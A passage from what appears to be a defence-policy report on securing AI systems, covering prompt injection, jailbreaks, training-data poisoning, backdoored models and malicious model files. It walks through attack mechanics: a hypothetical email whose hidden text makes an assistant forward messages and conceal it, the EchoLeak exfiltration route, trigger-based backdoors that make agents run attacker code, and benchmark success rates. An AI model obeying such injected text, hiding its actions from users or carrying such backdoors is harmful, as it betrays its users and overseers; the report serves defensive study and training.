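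The case for longer testing is that a new model has new weights, so a good result for its predecessor does not carry over. Attackers can practise on a commercial model from the day it comes out until people stop using it, whereas DoD's testers would have a month at most. Some failures appear only after a unit connects the model to its own files and tools, which no central test can fully reproduce. If one turns up later, the department may have to wait for the vendor to retrain the model.

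Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses. The case for speed is good for a chat assistant that can only produce text for someone to check. It is much weaker for an agent that can send mail or for software that recommends targets. DoD could put a new model on the portal within 30 days but withhold access to tools and sensitive systems until the model passed further tests. It could also keep the previous version ready in case the new one failed. This approach would fit the House text, which covers shared platforms and excludes systems that serve a single mission. It would fit Hegseth's strategy less well, because the strategy calls for rapid model updates "across all echelons".

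### What the June 2026 memorandum adds

The president's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security takes precedence over the department's own policies. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, it calls for rapidly onboarding the most advanced models from multiple vendors. Using several vendors protects the department if one withdraws its product or suffers a breach. But each model needs its own tests, so adding vendors means more testing.

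Agencies must also ensure that no company or other entity can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on. This is probably the memorandum's most useful provision for security staff. A vendor's unannounced update to a model can invalidate earlier tests, and requiring approval gives DoD a chance to repeat them. The requirement could also delay urgent fixes, such as a new version of a model trained to resist a newly discovered injection attack. The policy therefore needs an emergency procedure with a named official who can approve such a change within hours.

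The president's memorandum also requires annual review of key guidance. Section 1512 has no such requirement, but DoD's issuance rules already formally require offices to review their documents every year. If the AI security policy counts as key guidance, the memorandum would somewhat reinforce that requirement.

### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its internal rules in Joint Service Publications, which usually separate a mandatory directive from optional guidance. The directive in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, appeared in November 2024. It covers AI as a whole, including ethics, law and safety, and requires the main defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers. An auditor therefore knows whom to ask. This is harder to work out in DoD, where the CIO, the AI office, the authorizing official and the commander share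 the responsibility. The disadvantage of the directive's breadth is that readers must divide their attention between security and many other subjects.

A separate British document, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, deals only with security. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published it in January 2025 for organisations across the economy. The first of its 13 principles is to raise awareness of AI security threats and risks. Organisations that follow the code include AI security in staff training, tailor the training to people's roles, and review its content regularly to respond to serious new threats.

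The British code's training provisions are better drafted than section 1515, which does not require training to be tailored to staff roles or regularly reviewed. The code is voluntary, unlike DoD's duties, but section 1512 lets the department decide what its training requirements should contain. It could therefore adopt the British provisions on roles and regular review almost word for word.

### One phrase, from statute to lesson

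Section 1512, as reproduced by AGORA, names "adversarial prompt injection" but includes no guidance on what to do about it. Several people have to add that guidance before the phrase affects how a clerk or an engineer works.

The policy's writers come first. They could write that components "will protect AI systems against prompt injection", but nobody could tell whether a component had obeyed. A more useful version would be:

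> Before connecting a language model to email, files or other systems, the system owner will show through testing that text in a document cannot make the model send, change or delete anything without a person's approval. The owner will also measure how often such text alters the model's answers and report the rate to the authorizing official.

This wording specifies who must act, when, and what counts as failure. The first sentence is written on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and it limits what can happen next. The second is needed because a false ranking of three bids does harm even if the assistant never sends or deletes anything.

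Security staff then choose the controls. The Department of Defense guide recommends five relevant ones for both the infrastructure and the model, although it does not link them to injection:

- AC-6, least privilege, lets the assistant read the bids but keeps it out of the system that awards contracts.
- SI-10, input validation, checks what goes in. In ordinary software it might reject letters in a date field. Natural language has no such simple rule, so here it can remove hidden text but will miss many attacks.
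- SI-15, output filtering, checks what comes out before it reaches a person or another system.
- AT-2 and AT-3 require general training for all users and role-based training for particular jobs.

Next, testers check whether the controls work. They might add a hostile instruction to copies of 300 bids, varying the instruction's wording and position and the bid's file format. They give the assistant the original and altered versions of each bid, then count how often the bid's ranking changes and how often the assistant attempts a forbidden action.

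A perfect score would still leave some doubt. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true success rate *p* is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

which for 300 attempts is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who sent 100 doctored documents would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the test, and a capable adversary will look for different ones. The system owner should therefore rely on AC-6 to prevent the worst outcomes, use the test to estimate the remaining risk, and repeat it whenever the model changes.

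Finally, course designers write the learning objectives. A good one for ordinary users is: "Given an AI ranking that does not match the bids, the learner sets the ranking aside, keeps the files and reports the problem." An instructor can observe this, unlike "Understand prompt injection", and it does not unfairly expect a logistics officer to spot white text on a white page. It would fit into the general cybersecurity course that DoD must revise under section 1515, also reproduced by AGORA. Someone who builds agents needs a harder exercise: "Given an agent with access to mail, files and payments, the learner removes every permission its task does not require, then demonstrates that a doctored document cannot make the agent misuse the rest."

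## Attacks on training data and model files

An attacker can compromise an AI system months before anyone at DoD uses it. The attacker can target the data the model learns from, the file that holds its weights, or the companies and websites that supply them.

The usual names for these attacks overlap. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase or a mark on a vehicle. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the finished weights, and either method can be part of a supply chain attack. The table describes typical cases.

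| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | Effect | Trace | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Collection, labelling or retraining | A way to add or change some examples | The model learns something false | Odd examples, wrong labels, records that do not match | Data steward, labeller |
| Backdoor | Training or storage; acts during use | Influence over data or weights, and a trigger that will turn up in use | Wrong behaviour, but only with the trigger | Almost none in ordinary tests | Specialist tester, engineer |
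| Model tampering | Storage, transfer or installation | Permission to change the file or its settings | Anything from lower accuracy to a backdoor | A changed file, an unexplained entry in a log | Engineer, administrator |
| Model serialization attack | Loading of the file | An engineer who opens the file | Harmful code runs on the machine | Scanner alert, unexpected network traffic | Engineer, network defender |
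| Supply chain attack | Before delivery to DoD | Access to a supplier, dataset or download site | Any of the above | Gaps in the record of origin | Buyer, data steward, engineer |

A data steward is the person who answers for a dataset's origin and quality and decides who may change it.

### How much poison a language model needs

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest models, the attacker would then have to write an impractical amount of text.

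Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They then gave the trained models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how garbled the continuations were.

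The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents in the training text and hardly at all on their share of it. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, although the largest had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

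The team tested a narrow effect, in which the model suddenly prints gibberish, a nuisance that users would notice. They did not check whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A related backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

Souly and colleagues did find the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 gave little protection. Developers often get such examples from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. However, Souly and colleagues acknowledged that researchers have not studied well how practical this would be.

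A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took models through the whole course of training to test a more dangerous behaviour. Their trigger was meant to make an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They put poison only in the initial training text, which totalled about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from the web. They then used clean data to turn models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights into agents that run commands on a computer.

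When 0.1 per cent of the web text was poisoned, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for the mid-sized agent and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. The trigger was a folder name containing a particular company's name. Such names come up in ordinary work, so the attacker doesn't need to send anything once the agent is in use. When the trigger was instead a rare string of symbols that the attacker had to supply to the agent, the largest agent's figure fell to 10.5 per cent.

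Counting the best of 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is. A prompt that works only 8 per cent of the time has a 93 per cent chance of working at least once in 32 independent attempts. A busy agent may well make that many attempts, however. A more important caveat is that poisoning 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens takes 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as much text as in Souly's 250 documents. But the largest model still sometimes responded to the trigger when the poisoned share fell to 0.0005 per cent, which is close to the amount of text in Souly's documents.

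So nobody has shown that 250 documents can plant a reliable, dangerous backdoor in an assistant of the kind DoD uses. But the two experiments make it unwise to rely on a huge dataset, or on later clean training, to neutralize the poison. Filtering it out is also hard, because the most effective poison that Hu and colleagues tried was plain prose, such as a technical note that mentioned the trigger and the command as though they were routine.

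NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and other American and allied agencies, suggests adding clean examples to "outnumber" the poisoned ones if those are few. Souly's experiments, published five months later, give little reason to expect this to work against a backdoor.

The agencies' warning about cost has held up better. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address on the list controls what later users download from it. Buying enough expired addresses to poison a dataset effectively can cost about $1,000, and in one case $60. NSA recommends that organisations avoid web-crawled data for now if they lack the resources to check it.

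### One poisoned batch in an image classifier

Suppose an Army unit has a classifier that sorts vehicles in drone pictures into military and civilian. Engineers periodically retrain it on 10,000 new pictures from the field, 3,000 of which come from a contractor already labeled. An adversary wants its trucks to pass as civilian whenever they carry a certain roof panel. It recruits an employee of the contractor, who slips 1,000 pictures of military trucks with the panel into the batch, labeled "civilian".

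A tenth of the data is a lot to poison, but an attack on images may need that much. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch institute TNO tried a similar attack on software that detects military vehicles. They used visible patches because an adversary could fix a real one to a tank. The attack worked only when they poisoned a substantial part of the data, so they questioned how practical it was. The attack is more practical for someone inside a firm that supplies nearly a third of the pictures.

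#### Collection

The data steward has the first chance to notice something, when the batch arrives. The pictures' times and places may not match the flight records, or the same panel may appear on trucks in unrelated places. Liezenga and colleagues assume that nobody inspects a large dataset in full, because it is rarely feasible. But the steward need not look at everything. If a third of the contractor's pictures contain poison, the chance that ten random ones include at least one is

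1 − (2/3)^10 ≈ 98 per cent

The steward still has to notice that the label is wrong or the panel looks odd. The check is also much less likely to find poisoned pictures when they are rarer. If only three of the 3,000 were poisoned, the same check would find one about 1 per cent of the time. In Souly's largest training set, fewer than two tokens in a million came from poisoned documents. At that rate, spot checks of web text are close to useless.

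#### Labelling

A second labeller who had not seen the contractor's labels would call the trucks military, and the disagreements would be concentrated in one supplier's batch. This is probably the best opportunity to detect this version of the attack, and the unit misses it if it accepts the contractor's labels as they are.

A more careful attacker could keep every label correct. *Mirage (2026)* describes a backdoor of this kind in software that recognises objects in laser scans. The attacker adds a patch to some objects, and a labeller could check the whole batch without finding a mistake.

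#### Training

The engineer sees the error fall as usual, because the model learns the panel in the same way as it learns wheels and turrets. To check for this, the engineer can train one model with the contractor's pictures and another without them, and compare their answers. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's cyber security centre, the NSA and agencies from six other countries issued in March 2026, recommends comparisons of this kind but says they may cost too much for low-risk systems. The two models would agree about ordinary trucks and differ only on those with the panel, so the comparison should include the contractor's own batch.

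#### Testing

Let *a* be the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures, *s* the share of panel-bearing trucks that it misreads, and *q* the share of test pictures that show such trucks. The tester then measures

accuracy = (1 − *q*) · *a* + *q* · (1 − *s*)

Old, trusted test footage contains no panels, so *q* is zero and *s* drops out of the formula. Even if the backdoor worked every time, the tester would still see a score of, for example, 95 per cent. If one test picture in a thousand showed the panel and the classifier misread 97 per cent of those, the score would fall only to 94.9 per cent. With 2,000 test pictures, chance alone typically moves the score by about half a point.

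Testing on new data can make the poisoning harder to detect. If the tester sets aside a random tenth of the new pictures for testing, about 100 of the test pictures will be poisoned and carry the false label. The classifier will label those trucks civilian, which matches the false label, so the test will count about 100 wrong answers as correct. NCSC-NZ warns that a comparison is invalid if the reference data is also poisoned. An independently labelled test set would expose the problem if it included pictures from the contractor.

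Experiments show that a backdoor can work with little loss of accuracy on clean images. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning (2026)* found that backdoors in simple classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing worked between 96.7 and 100 per cent of the time. Accuracy on clean images shifted by at most 1.2 percentage points for digits. The largest loss for clothing was 3.3 points, when a fifth of the training data was poisoned. These images are small and easy to classify, but *DETOUR (2026)* also found that a backdoor can leave an object detector's performance on ordinary images intact.

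#### Use

Months later, the drone films an adversary's truck with a panel on its roof, and the classifier labels it as civilian. An analyst who looks at the picture may correct the label but has little reason to suspect sabotage, since the classifier gets one picture in 20 wrong anyway. If the software shows only the vehicles labeled as military, the analyst won't see the truck at all.

Analysts' corrections can still help if somebody collects them. An engineer who compared 15 misread trucks might notice that they all had the same roof, a pattern that a single error wouldn't reveal. Monitoring the overall error rate would probably miss this. The NSA advises operators to suspect an attack when a system's performance changes abruptly and natural drift when it changes slowly, but a backdoor that affects a handful of trucks barely changes the average.

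### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

DoD obtains many models without their training data, so it also needs ways to examine models trained by others. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models, when the examiner has similar models for comparison. In large models the signs become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that reliably produces it. It was arguably more successful in the programme's trials, but it takes far more computing. Techniques that work on images often fail on language. The IARPA team considers the traditional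 methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

A search can also find triggers that nobody planted. Models learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an adversary can exploit these too. If a search of the Army unit's classifier identified roof panels as a trigger, the engineers would have to fix the problem even though they could not tell from the model alone whether it came from sabotage or a coincidence in the data.

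Removing a backdoor is also difficult. Reese and colleagues found no way to do it with certainty while preserving the model's normal performance. The Army unit can instead go back to the previous version and retrain it without the contractor's batch, provided that it kept both the old model and a record of which pictures came from whom. With a commercial language model, only the vendor can do that.

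### Model files that run code

Serialization means saving a model as a file. Some formats store little more than numbers, but Pickle, Python's native format, also stores instructions for rebuilding the model. An attacker can add an instruction that starts a program as soon as an engineer loads the file. The program might steal passwords or give the attacker control of the machine. The model may still work perfectly, so testing its answers would not reveal the attack.

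Pickle has been hard to get rid of. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, 44.9 per cent of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, contained pickle files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3 per cent of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes older repositories, but they suggest that newer models use the format much less. The pickle files that remain include models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so engineers may still have to deal with pickle when a model comes from a reputable developer.

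Engineers have two main defences, restricted loaders and scanners. A restricted loader blocks any instruction that is not on an approved list. It is safer, but Kellas and colleagues found that the standard one would reject at least one file in 15.4 per cent of the pickle-only repositories they sampled. Some makers of AI software switch it off so that harmless models will load.

Scanners check a model file for dangerous instructions before anyone opens it. Hugging Face's scanner uses a blacklist of dangerous functions, so an attacker can try to evade it by using one that is not on the list. ReversingLabs, a security company, found harmful models on the site that the scanner had not flagged. The scanner also raises false alarms. In a test by Qin and colleagues, it flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25.1 per cent. At that rate, if 10 files in 10,000 were malicious and the scanner caught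 all of them, an engineer would have to find those 10 among about 2,500 false alarms. Under time pressure, many engineers would probably start dismissing the warnings without checking them. Qin and colleagues' own scanner did better, catching all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagging only 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones.

Models in safer file formats can also carry malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, a format that security researchers generally consider one of the safer ones. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, but the number of victims could be lower because one person can download a file repeatedly and never run it. Five in 3.27 million is a tiny share,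 though the count covers only GGUF models.

The main attacker hid a program for taking over Windows computers in a part of the model file that normal software never reads. Days later, the attacker altered the model's chat template, the settings that wrap extra text around each prompt. The model then began its answers with a command that would unpack the hidden program if the user ran it. An engineer who had checked only the chat template of the original version would have found nothing wrong. This is a rare case in which an ordinary user could notice the attack, because the command appears on the screen. A user who knows never to run a command that a chat assistant offers unasked would stop the attack.

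Attackers can now automate this work. In the same week, an AI agent uploaded fake models to Hugging Face that stole passwords and keys from anyone who loaded them, according to *ThreatRoundup's An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys (2026)*. The site disabled all 13 repositories that day, and the security firm JFrog, which discovered them, found no real victims. The site had shown no warning for one of the fakes, even though it contained no weights.

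Attackers can also target the sites that host models for download. *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Hugging Face confirmed in July that it had been hit by an attack powered by an AI agent. Intruders who gained permission to change files on such a site could tamper with a model that thousands of organisations had already checked and trusted. Engineers can detect a later change by comparing the file with a record of the original, but this does not help if the original was bad.

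### The few people who can notice

Buyers can question vendors before receiving any files. NCSC-NZ lists questions to ask, such as where the training data comes from and how the vendor checks that nobody has altered the data or the saved model. A vendor that cannot answer is a poor choice for a system that recommends targets. However, buyers have only the vendor's word for the answers. NSA suggests demanding formal certification that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data, but this would not cover poisoned data that nobody has found yet.

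After delivery, the work falls to data stewards, labellers, engineers, administrators and specialist testers. NSA addresses much of its advice to "data consumers", its term for technical staff who build or run AI systems with data that others produced. The term does not cover a logistics officer who uses GenAI.mil. The officer never handles the training data or the model file, and if a trigger appears, the wrong answer looks like any other mistake.

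Ordinary users can still report strange results, but teaching all 1.7 million users of the portal about data poisoning would add very little protection. It would be better to give that hour of training to the steward who accepts the contractor's pictures and the tester who decides which of them go into the test set.

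## Attacks on AI systems in use

Once in use, DoD's AI systems constantly take in material from outsiders, such as emails, suppliers' bids, web pages and pictures of an adversary's trucks, and any of it can carry an attack.

### Who attacks whom

Prompt injection and jailbreaks both use ordinary words, so people often confuse them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose intentions the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user gets around the developer's rules, for instance by presenting a request for weapon-making instructions as a scene in a novel. Prompt injection is an attack on the user by a third party, usually to steal data, change files or send messages.

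The white sentence in the supplier's bid is an indirect injection, because the supplier never logs in to the assistant and only writes something that the assistant will later process. Direct injection is closer to a jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term for a user's attempt to override higher-ranking instructions, such as those an organisation writes for its own assistant. A sergeant who talks a personnel assistant into showing a colleague's medical record has carried out a direct injection, even if the developer never trained the model to refuse medical questions.

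A unit should respond differently to a jailbreak than to an indirect injection. The person who typed the prompt is the suspect in a jailbreak, and the log probably contains their name, but in an indirect injection that person is the victim. If a unit punishes victims, its staff will report fewer attacks.

### Why injection is hard to remove

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for almost 30 years. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something harmless, such as a surname, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this by sending their own command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database can never run the surname as a command.

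A technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argued in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent cure. If *s* stands for the engineers' standing instructions, *u* for the user's request and *d* for a document, the model computes

P(next fragment | *s*, *u*, *d*)

and nothing in this calculation gives *d* less authority than *s*. Even the marks that developers put around a document are only more text.

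David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. He calls language models "inherently confusable", and suggests that they may be a poor fit for a system whose owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns against filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

His argument rules out a guarantee for the model itself. It does not establish how often a well-trained model will fail, or how much damage a failure can do if engineers have limited what the system is allowed to access.

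### A hidden instruction in a staff officer's mail

In a hypothetical case, a major on a logistics staff has an AI assistant that can search the mailbox, summarise messages and send new ones. The attack below follows an example in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models.

| Step | In the system | On the major's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An attacker emails a fake trade-fair newsletter. Its hidden text tells AI assistants to forward the last month's messages about fuel deliveries to an outside address and not to mention it. | An unread newsletter |
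| 2 | The major asks for a summary of the morning's mail. | The request |
| 3 | The software fetches 40 emails, including the newsletter, and passes them to the model as one text. | A sign that the assistant is working |
| 4 | The model follows the hidden instruction and calls the search tool, then the send tool. | The same sign |
| 5 | The mail system accepts the messages, because the assistant is allowed to send mail for the major. | Nothing, or new items in the Sent folder |
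| 6 | The model writes the summary. | A good summary of the morning's mail |

The usual advice about suspicious email would not have helped, because the major did not click on a link or open the newsletter. If the assistant had to ask before sending, the major would have had one good chance to stop the attack, at step 5, when the assistant asked for approval to send a message to an unfamiliar address. Otherwise, the next person who could have noticed the attack was an administrator checking outgoing mail.

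Some attacks make an AI assistant hide information from its user without sending anything. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fake marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline, and coworkers would probably blame the user's carelessness. Most agents keep a record of their actions that would reveal the manipulation, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

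An injection can also make the assistant worse at the task the user gave it. In the *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark, GPT-4o-mini, an older model, completed 77.5 per cent of its tasks without an attack and 62.6 per cent with one. A user might notice the poorer work, but it isn't a reliable sign of an attack because assistants write bad summaries for many other reasons.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how it worked.

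The attacker sent an employee one email containing instructions for Copilot. Microsoft's injection filter missed them because they were phrased as a normal business request to a human reader. When the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, it retrieved the email along with confidential files. Copilot then included an image in its answer, with the confidential data in the image's web address. The employee's program automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data out. Microsoft had blocked images from unknown websites, but the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

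The email also told Copilot not to refer to it. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

EchoLeak worked because Copilot could read both a stranger's email and internal documents, and because the program that displayed its answers could contact the internet. The attack succeeded even though Copilot could not send email by itself. This matters for DoD because an assistant that only answers questions may seem safe to connect to sensitive files.

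Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against real victims. Customers did not have to do anything to get the fix, and could not have made it themselves. The case shows that the attack was feasible in a widely used product, but does not show how common such thefts are.

### How often injection succeeds

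#### The 2025 experiments

The largest early test was a public competition that the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 leading models. The agents did simulated jobs in 44 scenarios, with rules to follow and tools to use. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts (about 3.4 per cent) made an agent break its rules, and every model failed repeatedly.

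Zou and colleagues also measured success per session, in which a participant could make several attempts. Indirect attacks worked in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct ones in 5.7 per cent. When the goal was a forbidden action rather than forbidden words, the figures were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so this was not a controlled comparison. The result is still a concern for an organisation that relies on login controls, because an indirect attacker doesn't need an account.

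Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead tested 12 published defences against injection or jailbreaks. The original evaluations had reported attack success close to zero for most of them, but had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. Nasr's team used a program that proposed an attack, scored the result, changed the wording and tried again, with plenty of computing power. More than 500 people also attacked defences in a competition.

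Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Two of them tried to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the document. The attack success rate against these two had been as low as 1 per cent with a fixed list of attacks, but it rose above 95 per cent with the adaptive program. Of the four filters that screen the text for injections, three let through more than 90 per cent of the adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71 per cent.

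Many of the successful texts looked like routine office messages. One was a note about a supposed new company policy requiring staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain temporary file. A filter strict enough to block it would also block a lot of legitimate mail. On a selected set of scenarios, the human attackers together succeeded every time, compared with 69 per cent for the program.

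The team deliberately ignored the resources an attack required, because they wanted to know whether a determined attacker could break each defence. Their figures therefore do not predict how a filter would perform against someone who copies an old attack from a website. DoD has to expect such attackers as well as determined ones, and the team concedes that filters can stop some copied attacks.

#### Current models

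Later competitions suggest that models have improved, though by very different amounts. Dziemian and colleagues describe one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack usually counted as a success only if it triggered a harmful action and kept any mention of it out of the model's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers knew more than an outsider normally would, because they could read the whole conversation and were told exactly which action to trigger. But each had only one turn to influence the agent.

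One attack template worked with minimal changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It described the model as being inside a simulation and included a fake control panel. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model also succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the others. Because the same text can defeat several models, buying them from several vendors, as the president's June 2026 memorandum requires, gives only limited protection against injection.

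Gray Swan has repeated the competition through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, one of the eight companies with which DoD made its agreements on classified networks. Developers now use attacks from these contests as a common benchmark. It estimates how often at least one of 15 attempts will succeed in a given scenario:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
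|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5 per cent |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor | 27.0 per cent |

The figures for Astra and Sol come from OpenAI, and the rest come from Anthropic. Anthropic's figures for most other developers' models were between 24 and 53 per cent. The two companies used slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks, so small differences mean little.

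In OpenAI's internal tests, Sol resisted 96.23 per cent of indirect attacks and Astra resisted 99.79 per cent, which cut failures by a factor of about 18. But OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker and tests them with the same approach, so the outside benchmark is probably the better guide.

Defences have also improved for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 an automated attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on 17.8 per cent of single attempts and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. By September, Anthropic counted two successes in 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1, in two of 14 scenarios. That is a large drop for seven months, although the tests may not have been identical.

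Attackers improved as well. In February, the same kind of attack on Opus 4.6 in a programming environment failed in all 200 attempts. By September, Gray Swan had trained a stronger attacker, which succeeded at least once against the Fable 5.1 product in 38 of 40 programming scenarios. Anthropic considers this test far more favourable to the attacker than real life, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. Adding detectors for injected text cut the share of successful attempts from 57 to 13 per cent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

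All of those successes without the detectors went through an older model, Opus 4.8, which receives the risky cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.1 filters out. The attacker never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter was meant to prevent misuse, but it exposed users to injection. A DoD tester who examined only the model named in the contract would have missed this, so the test has to cover the complete product with every filter and fallback switched on.

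Low scores should be read with similar care. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a coding agent that scored 0.00 per cent in a commissioned test. A researcher then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts. *FrontierBreach*, by PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Organisations also do not always run the newest model, and an average of 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded against the mostly older models in *INFUSE*.

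#### From one attempt to many

Estimates of the risk from repeated attempts often assume that the attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. Independent attempts would give 38 per cent within ten, which is close, and 99 per cent within 100, which is much too high, probably because the average combines scenarios in which almost no attack works with others in which many do. An official who knows only the average will overestimate the risk in the first kind of scenario and underestimate it in the second, so testers should report results for each scenario.

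The same caution applies to an email sent to thousands of inboxes. With a success rate of 0.1 per cent, an email that reached 100,000 identical assistants might work on almost none of them or on a great many, rather than on about 100, because the same model would process the same text each time.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak alone may get a model to produce harmful code, but it does not give the user access to additional files. The danger is greater when the user is an intruder with a stolen password, or when the model can also carry out the actions it describes.

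Developers have also made jailbreaks harder. OpenAI reports high refusal rates in its latest tests, in which half of the known jailbreak prompts came from an attacker program that it had kept out of training. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tried four families of automated attack on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it had worked. Even the best-tested models still gave some harmful answers under sustained automated attack.

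Military staff may also have honest reasons to try to get around a model's refusals. A model may refuse to tell a chemical defence officer how a nerve agent spreads because of a safeguard meant to stop terrorists. The quickest way around the refusal is to reword the question until the model answers. A course that only forbids this will leave the officer without an answer, so it should also cover whom to ask for a tool that permits the work.

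### When staff leak the data themselves

Data can leak without an attacker or a software malfunction. For example, a captain who has to turn a list of names, units and arrival dates into a table by the evening might paste it into a free chatbot on a personal phone. DoD's filters cannot stop the text because it does not pass through DoD's network. The list is then on a company's server, where DoD cannot control who reads it. The company's terms govern how long the list is kept and whether developers may train on it.

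User behaviour matters more here than in any other attack or accident in this section. The major in the earlier example could not see the hidden instruction, but the captain can see both the list and the name of the chatbot, and can prevent the leak by not pasting the list. Staff therefore need a rule they can apply in a few seconds about which tools are approved for which kinds of information. The kind of information is easy to forget, but GenAI.mil is cleared only up to sensitive unclassified data, so pasting a secret paragraph into that approved portal is also a leak. Deleting the names may not prevent a leak if the dates and units still reveal a deployment.

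A captain who realises the mistake should immediately report what information was shared and which system received it. Deleting the conversation first would deprive security staff of the best record of what had leaked, and the company may still keep its copy.

Staff will find the rule easier to follow if the approved tool is good. Until DoD publishes figures on the use of unapproved tools, outsiders cannot tell how often such leaks happen.

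### Copying a model through its answers

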